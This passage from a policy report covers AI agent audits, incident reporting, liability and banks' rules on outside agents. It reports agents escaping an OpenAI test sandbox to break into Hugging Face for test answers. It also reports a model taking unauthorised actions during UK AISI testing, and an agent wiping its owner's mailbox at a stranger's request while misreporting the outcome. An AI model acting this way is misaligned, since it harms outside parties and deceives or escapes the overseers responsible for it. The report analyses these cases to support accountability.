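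The strongest evidence comes from an independent audit with internal access, in which auditors read the company's records, question its staff and choose their own tests. The value of such an audit still depends heavily on how long the auditors have and who controls what they publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement. The assessment fell well short of a full audit. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and had ten business days of access for a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary for the system card before METR signed off on it.

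### What developers disclose about their agents

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of AI agents in use. They found plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about safety. Fewer than 10% of the 67 systems came with an external safety evaluation.

The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 agents in more depth. To qualify, an agent had to act with considerable independence, have many users or a prominent developer, and be available to the public for general use. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent, in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety.

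Only five of the 30 agents (17%) had published results from the developer's own safety tests, and seven (23%) had published information about third-party testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

These shares measure only what developers published. A developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish the results of an easy test. The Index also leaves out agents that banks and hospitals build for their own use, and its data end in 2025. Still, a buyer who relied on public documents to compare the safety of these agents would have found most of the information missing.

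### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's reviewers then read the internal version and gave their assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

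The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still could not establish whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. They had read a report about the company's systems but had not inspected the systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

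METR had much wider access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. The public therefore got a better-informed assessment but saw less of the evidence for it. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

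*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an omission from Anthropic's public report in August. That report put the speed-up from AI at less than double, while the internal version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

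Preparing for an outside check can also expose mistakes. In July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth case while assembling records for METR, in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

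In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR permanent, employee-like access to AI companies, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only such authority as Anthropic can take away. METR acknowledges the ties, but they do not seem to have stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank examiner can demand records by law and recommend penalties, while METR can only publish its opinion, and sometimes only with the company's consent.

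### Checks that the public cannot see

Since January 2025, a US federal rule has covered predictive tools that come with certified health-record software. The developer must give hospitals and clinics access to 31 facts about such a tool, including the data behind it and its test results. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement to reduce the burden on developers. The rule never covered a separate service like Doctronic's, so a clinic that wants the same facts about such an agent needs to ask for them in the contract.

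Bank examiners can see far more than a buyer at a hospital can, but their findings are confidential, and a bank is not allowed to publish its own rating. One reason is that a bad rating could make customers withdraw their money all at once. The public usually learns of a problem only if the regulator issues a formal order.

The Pentagon's independent test office reports to Congress every year and publishes an unclassified version that omits details that could help an enemy. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. Outsiders can't tell whether the remaining staff have time to test autonomous weapons properly.

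Secrecy doesn't rule out accountability in Bovens's sense. An examiner who can read everything and impose consequences holds a bank to account better than many readers of a system card could. But customers then have to trust the examiner, and they have little evidence of how well the examiner does the job until a bank fails.

### Duties to report incidents

Some disclosure is compulsory after something goes wrong. The rules differ in what counts as an incident and how quickly a company must report it:

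| Rules | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms | A major incident in computer systems that support critical services | Financial regulator | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and 24 hours after discovery; fuller reports follow |
| EU medical devices | A death or serious harm to health that the device may have caused | National device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat |
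| US medical devices | A death, a serious injury, or a fault likely to cause one if it recurs | FDA | 30 days for the manufacturer; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| California, most capable models | A critical safety incident | State emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

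The financial deadlines are the shortest, but the threshold for reporting is high. An incident counts as major if it affects critical services and either an intruder gets in or the damage crosses at least two of several limits, such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in costs. If a refund agent overpaid 300 customers by €200 each, the bank would lose €60,000 but might not have to report it. Whether an agent's bad judgement counts as a computer incident is also debatable, because the EU's definition concerns events that compromise the security of a firm's systems.

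The medical rules depend on someone suspecting the device, which is unlikely when the harm from a wrong renewal develops slowly.

A break-in that injures nobody may fall outside California's law. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The state also keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries.

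### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were behind the break-in. A week later it added that they had also entered four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

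OpenAI disclosed the breach within two days of the July alert, but eight weeks after the first warning sign. Reporting deadlines usually run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that fails to connect its own warning signs gets more time to report. A duty to report near misses could have brought outsiders in earlier. OpenAI has accepted that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

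Precise dates and causes also matter when others collect incidents to learn from them. GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a brief for policymakers in Virginia, dates the break-in to 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement. Its main text also attributes a leak of 483,126 patients' records to an AI agent, but its notes attribute the leak to a misconfigured database.

OpenAI commissioned outside help. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's account of what the agents did. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation of why the models behaved as they did. But *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own inquiry.

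OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, and lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report this time but may not require one next time. Hennis (2026) is less sure in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The main doubt is whether the Act covers the model that led the intrusion, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which strengthens the case that OpenAI had to report.

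The European Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In October the AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews). In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general also opened inquiries.

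OpenAI accepted that its models had carried out the intrusion and promised stronger safeguards, but described agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nguyen and colleagues consider that description misleading. Staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, decided after the first that they did not need to stop the test, and resumed testing on 7 July after partial repairs. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people chose to continue after warnings, much like the driver who knew about his epilepsy. In partial defence, OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know what another team had seen in May. If so, this was more a problem of many hands than a responsibility gap.

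Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation. He also asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins was harsher in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, calling the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

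Organisations that test AI models need to report incidents, as developers do. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed an incident in its testing of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does by default.

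### Whether disclosure leads to warranted trust

Disclosure can increase trust without making that trust more justified. In 2016, René Kizilcec tested this with 103 students on an online course, who received grades based on their classmates' marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they also read a short explanation of how it worked. The explanation did not make the grades more accurate. The result was worse in the FCA's credit experiment, where extra detail made people more confident but less accurate.

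Performance figures seem to help more. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach reported in 2019 that people relied more on a model when told it was more accurate, but adjusted their reliance after seeing how it performed. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, participants saw a model's confidence in each prediction and, as they should, followed it more when its confidence was higher. Their decisions did not become more accurate overall, partly because people and the model tended to do poorly on the same cases.

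These experiments used simple tasks, and most participants were members of the public. None tested whether a system card or an audit leads a bank or hospital to choose a safer agent. A buyer therefore has good reason to ask for error rates on tasks like its own, then compare them with the results of a small trial.

### Selective disclosure

A company can publish only true statements and still mislead people by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time, and its developer runs ten batches of 100 tests. There is about a 72% chance that at least one batch will have two failures or fewer. If the developer publishes only the best batch, the agent will probably appear to fail less than half as often as it does.

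Buyers may read a blank in a system card too generously, although in theory they should assume the worst. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested that theory with a game in a study published in 2021. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. This player earned more if the other guessed high, while the other earned more for guessing correctly. A player with a 5 should reveal it, so silence would mean 4 or less. A player with a 4 should then reveal it too, and so on, until silence could only mean a 1. In practice, players often hid low numbers, and the others guessed too high when they heard nothing.

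*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses several embarrassing admissions in Anthropic's August report, including a case in which unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. These admissions are a reason to take the company's other statements more seriously, but it could still have left out something worse.

A developer can make selective reporting harder by publishing its list of tests before running them, then reporting every result. Letting an auditor choose which records to read makes it harder still. If a problem affects 1% of an agent's transcripts, an auditor who picks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one example, provided the developer has supplied the full set and the auditor recognises the problem. Anthropic's missed transcripts show why an auditor should also check that the set is complete, for example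 by comparing it with billing records or network logs.

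## Dividing liability among developer, deployer and user

Logs, audits and incident reports can establish what an agent did, but somebody still has to pay for the damage. Most countries have no special law on liability for AI agents, so victims depend on rules that judges and legislators made for people, companies and ordinary products.

### Four ways to claim

Suppose a home-care company uses an AI agent to control the heating in its clients' homes. During a freeze the agent turns off one client's heating, a pipe bursts, and the water does $20,000 of damage to the client's belongings. The client has four main ways to claim:

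| Route | Whom the client can sue | What the client must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Care company | The company broke a promise, and this caused the loss |
| Negligence | Care company, developer or both | The defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss |
| Employer's liability | Care company | An employee wrongfully caused the loss while doing their job |
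| Product liability | Developer | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the damage |

A contract claim is often the simplest, but the company's terms may limit what it pays, and the client probably has no contract with the developer.

In a negligence claim, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If an AI agent that controls a home's heating has a 1% chance each winter of letting the home freeze and causing $20,000 in damage, the expected damage is $200 per home. A $30 thermostat would keep the home above freezing whatever the agent does, so a company that left it out would probably be negligent.

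What counts as foreseeing an agent's error also matters in court. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system reaches its decisions. Blycha and colleagues reply that, legally, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. They add that after so many published incidents, a deployer ought to know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Their argument is convincing for the burst pipe, because anyone who lets software control heating can foresee that the house might get cold.

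An employer pays for its employees' wrongs at work even if the employer was careful. This rule helps a client who was harmed because a technician ignored an alarm, but not one who was harmed when every employee behaved properly, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. A court could treat the AI agent like an employee. Reed and colleagues doubt that the comparison works, since an agent may confuse correlation with causation or accept risks that the company using it would refuse.

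### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and owes the principal loyalty and obedience. A deal the agent makes without authority may not bind the principal, and the agent may have to compensate the other party. Software cannot agree to duties, own money or appear in court. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

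In the US, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by 49 states, recognise contracts made by "electronic agents". Under the uniform act, a contract can be valid even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms. The act's official commentary describes the software as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. If a clinic's purchasing agent orders 1,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100, the clinic will probably have to pay for them.

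The UN's trade law commission adopted the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A supplier could probably rely on a two-doctor clinic's order for 1,000 boxes, but not on its order for a million. The Model Law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. It also covers only contracts, so it would not determine who pays for damage such as a burst pipe.

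The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

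The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But if an airline is liable for a chatbot's promise of a refund, it would probably also be liable for an agent that mishandled the refund.

A company that supplies AI can be its customers' legal agent, although the software itself cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens applications, had acted as the agent of the employers that used it. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable, but it shows that a vendor may be directly liable to people affected by its customers' decisions.

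### A deleted mailbox

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent takes instructions from someone who has no authority over it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 AI researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and virtual computers of their own.

One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher, Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it eventually proposed resetting the whole account. It asked Natalie twice to confirm, but never asked Chris. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and Chris had to reinstall the mail software by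 hand.

Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault. Natalie requested the reset, and Chris had not restricted who could give Ash orders. The developers of OpenClaw, the free software that connects the model to its tools, could have limited Ash's powers, and the developer of the underlying model, Kimi K2.5, could have trained it to refuse.

The paper lists the agents' unrestricted control of their computers among the research team's own choices, so the owner's side seems more at fault than OpenClaw's developers. Natalie also approved the reset twice, although the account was not hers. The model's developer was least directly involved, but a model that lets a stranger authorise the destruction of its owner's account is a poor basis for an assistant. The researchers designed the experiment to find failures, so it does not show how often they happen in ordinary use.

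### Sharing a $1,000,000 loss

Suppose an agent causes an outsider a loss of $1,000,000, and a court finds the deployer 60% at fault and the developer 40%. Many legal systems make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full sum from either. If the victim sues only the deployer, the deployer pays $1,000,000, claims $400,000 back from the developer, and bears the remaining $600,000.

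The contract between the developer and the deployer may cap what the developer owes, often at a year's fees. If the deployer pays $10,000 a month, it can then recover only $120,000 of a $1 million loss and bears the other $880,000.

| Situation | Deployer bears | Developer bears | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Cap of $120,000 | $880,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
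| Developer is bankrupt | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer is bankrupt, and each party owes only its own share | $600,000 | $0 | $400,000 |

The last row applies in US states that have limited or abolished joint liability. The cap does not bind the victim, who never agreed to it and can still sue the developer directly. But the contract may also require the deployer to reimburse the developer for such claims.

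A cap can also make a developer less careful. Suppose a $3,000 improvement would cut the yearly chance of this loss from 2% to 1%, saving an average of $10,000 a year. Without the cap, the developer's 40% share of that saving is $4,000, which is more than the improvement costs. The cap reduces the developer's saving to $1,200, so the developer has no financial reason to make the improvement.

Developers have a reasonable argument for capping their liability, because they may have thousands of customers and cannot know how much money or property each one puts at risk. A deployer knows this better and can restrict what the agent does. The argument is strong for ordinary errors but weak for faults that the developer knew about and did not disclose.

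### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. Software now counts as a product whether or not the customer pays for it, and even a careful manufacturer is liable for a defect. An agent is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

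The maker of a defective component, such as a language model, can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished agent. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's and then puts it into service. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns French businesses that selling an agent under their own brand also makes them manufacturers. A home-care company that used the heating agent as supplied would not be a manufacturer, so the client would have to sue it under national law.

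The directive's rules on evidence should help the client most. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer hand over relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. The court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer fails to hand over that evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Turning off the heating in a freeze would probably count as an obvious malfunction. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the client only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused the damage. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

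A developer stays liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Its liability isn't reduced when a third party contributes to the damage, so if someone uses hidden text on a web page to make a defective agent cause damage, the developer still owes the victim full compensation. No contract can limit the victim's claim, but the companies may divide the cost between themselves. The developer of a large product can agree to give up its right to recover money from a small company that supplied a faulty software component.

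The directive still leaves many victims without a claim:

- Only people can claim, not companies.
- The harm must be death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, or loss of data that is not used professionally. Someone whose agent only loses their money has no claim under the directive.
- Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.
- A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

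The exemption for undiscoverable defects should not cover well-known weaknesses such as prompt injection. If an agent does something entirely new, a court will have to decide whether the defect is that behaviour or the agent's general unpredictability.

### The proposal the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have given victims who sued for fault under national law, including some with purely financial losses, access to evidence and a presumption that the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

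The July break-in at Hugging Face shows two gaps in the remaining rules. Even if they had been in force, Hugging Face could not have used them against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company. The research model that led the intrusion had also never gone on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing.

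Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. However, the AI Act mostly works through duties, orders and fines, which do not compensate victims.

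### Proposals in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. The main federal hacking law is also poorly suited to agents because it punishes intentional access to a computer. If an agent breaks in without human direction, it may be hard to identify anyone who intended the access.

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents. The policy also sets up disputes over who should pay, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

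Members of Congress have proposed two ways to fill the gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make agents' operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft CLAIM Act on 7 October that would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

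The Senate bill would suit a victim such as Hugging Face, but not the client with the burst pipe, whose case involved no hacking. Neither proposal appears to have become law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

A court may answer some of these questions before Congress does. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case could help define reasonable care in testing an agent, unless the parties settle.

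### What insurers cover

A deployer facing a loss of $880,000 would want insurance, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to agents. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. Professional liability insurance covers financial loss from mistakes in a service, and cyber insurance covers hacking and data leaks. If an agent sends thousands of customers a wrong price, nobody has hacked the system and no property is damaged. The professional liability insurer might also dispute that an unsupervised decision by software was part of the service it insured.

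Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from the data company Verisk. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering claims from almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professionals. Other companies sell AI-specific cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A deployer therefore needs to check both its own exclusions and its developer's cover, since a developer without insurance may be unable to pay even its capped share.

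In theory, insurers could reward safety with lower premiums. If an agent has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. An insurer that adds 40% for its costs and profit would charge $28,000. If a spending limit enforced outside the model halves the risk, the premium falls to $14,000, which gives the deployer a good reason to install the limit.

Insurers have little data to set such prices. An insurer with 100 customers who use the limit and 100 who don't would expect one claim a year from the first group and two from the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Even with 1,000 customers in each group, 10 claims against 20 would leave some doubt about whether the limit made the difference. By the time the insurer had enough claims, developers would probably have replaced the models. For now, insurers can do more by refusing to cover agents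 without basic controls than by adjusting prices, much as they may require smoke alarms before insuring a building.

Agents also make losses harder for insurers to spread. House fires mostly happen independently, but thousands of companies may use the same model. If one bad update caused a $1,000,000 loss at each of 1,000 customers, the insurer would owe $1 billion after collecting $28 million in premiums that year. This helps explain why insurers exclude AI or keep their coverage limits low.

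### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for an agent pays for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. The victim does not have to find out what went wrong inside the agent, where the developer and deployer have the greatest advantage in knowledge. The responsible party also gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions a court would never have thought of.

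Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability will discourage deployers from using agents if they cannot manage or insure this exposure. That is a fair concern for a small clinic that cannot inspect its agent for faults. Making the deployer pay the victim first is workable only if the deployer can recover a proper share from the developer, and a liability cap of one year's fees may prevent that.

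Strict liability also has little effect on a company that cannot pay damages. If a firm with $100,000 in assets runs an agent that could cause a $1,000,000 loss, the firm can lose only a tenth of that amount. Compulsory insurance would solve this problem because the firm would have to pay for the whole risk in order to operate.

Under a 2018 British law, a self-driving car's insurer compensates people hurt while the car is driving itself, then can recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims don't have to examine the software to be paid. But cars are easier to insure than AI agents, because they have registration plates and insurers have a century of data on accidents. If a government required insurance for every AI agent while insurers were excluding AI, it would in effect ban many harmless agents. It would be more practical to require insurance only for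 agents that control dangerous equipment or large sums of other people's money, with a public or industry fund to cover losses too large for private insurers.

### Legal personhood for agents

Some researchers would make the agent itself answer for harm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can split up, so an agent could be sued without gaining the right to vote. They compare such an agent to a ship, which a court can seize under maritime law and sell to pay for damage, even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They imagine an agent that earns enough to rent its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or stop its software.

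Making an agent a legal person that can be sued, as a ship can be, would be useful in the rare case where the agent has money but no traceable owner. It would work badly for other agents because software is easy to copy, unlike a ship, which is valuable and hard to replace. A company could give its riskiest work to an agent with $5,000 in its account and leave the victim of a $1,000,000 loss to sue the agent. Personhood would then protect the company from liability it would otherwise have.

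In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) wants agents to hold their own assets and deal with people as economic equals, but accepts that courts cannot jail them or meaningfully fine them. Xu's proposal relies instead on automated contracts that hold a payment until the agent proves it has finished the job. These contracts can protect a customer who pays for a computation, but not a bystander who has no contract with the agent.

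If a legislature made AI agents legal persons, each agent would need enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it could do. Some person or company would have to provide that money, and it would usually be simpler to make them liable for the agent directly.

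## Who bears the loss when a financial agent errs

When an agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the customer will usually ask the bank for a refund first. The bank is easier to reach than the recipient or the agent's developer, and US law already makes banks refund many unauthorised payments. In the autumn of 2026, large US banks tried to stop outside agents from moving money, then rewrote their terms so that customers would pay for these agents' mistakes.

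### The October blocks

Meta launched its personal assistant Muse in September 2026, and by late October several large banks had found such agents in their customers' accounts. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, many customers had probably given an agent their username and password, which the banks' terms forbid. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that some agents also seemed to exceed their instructions, for example by contacting customer service on the user's behalf.

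*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan acted first and will keep outside agents out of customers' accounts until it has built tools to protect them. Bank of America has limited agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can still let some approved services read their account information.

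The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab's chief executive told Reuters that this was "not many", because few people yet use agents for their finances.

The banks cite fraud and unclear liability as their reasons. Critics suspect the banks also want to protect a cheap source of money. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, so a household with $10,000 in one earns $10 a year. An agent that moved the money to an account paying 3.3% would earn the household $330. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that found JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

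Both explanations fit what the banks have done so far, because a service that can only read balances can neither steal money nor move savings to a competitor. A better test would be whether the banks eventually let outside agents transfer money between a customer's own accounts. The risk of theft would be low, because the customer would keep the money, but the bank could still lose the deposit. Meanwhile, JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving customers' idle cash.

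### The November terms

A block can't stop an agent that the bank mistakes for the customer, so the banks also changed who pays if one gets through.

In a new section of its online user agreement, Citi (2026) warns customers against using outside agents and treats "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". Customers are responsible if the agent misunderstands them or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If the password they gave the agent is "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi also treats whatever anyone does with it as authorised, and the sentence saying so contains no exception for applicable law.

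*씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed customers that week, warning that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does. Citi told reporters it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their credentials. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since 24 November, requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

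An earlier version of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* already made customers who shared a password responsible for a third party's payments, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". In May, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treated all transactions by a customer's representatives as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". Banks wrote such clauses with relatives and bookkeepers in mind. Citi's clause on leaked passwords goes much further, because it makes the customer responsible for what a thief does.

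Robinhood, an investment app, also puts the risk on the user but gives them better ways to limit it. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood's agent accounts keep the money separate from the customer's other funds, let the customer set a firm spending limit, and have a button that shuts the agent off. A customer who puts $300 in the separate account knows roughly how much an agent could lose, unlike one who gives an agent the password to a main bank account.

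### What Regulation E protects

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, but not payments from business accounts or most wire transfers. A payment is unauthorised if somebody other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

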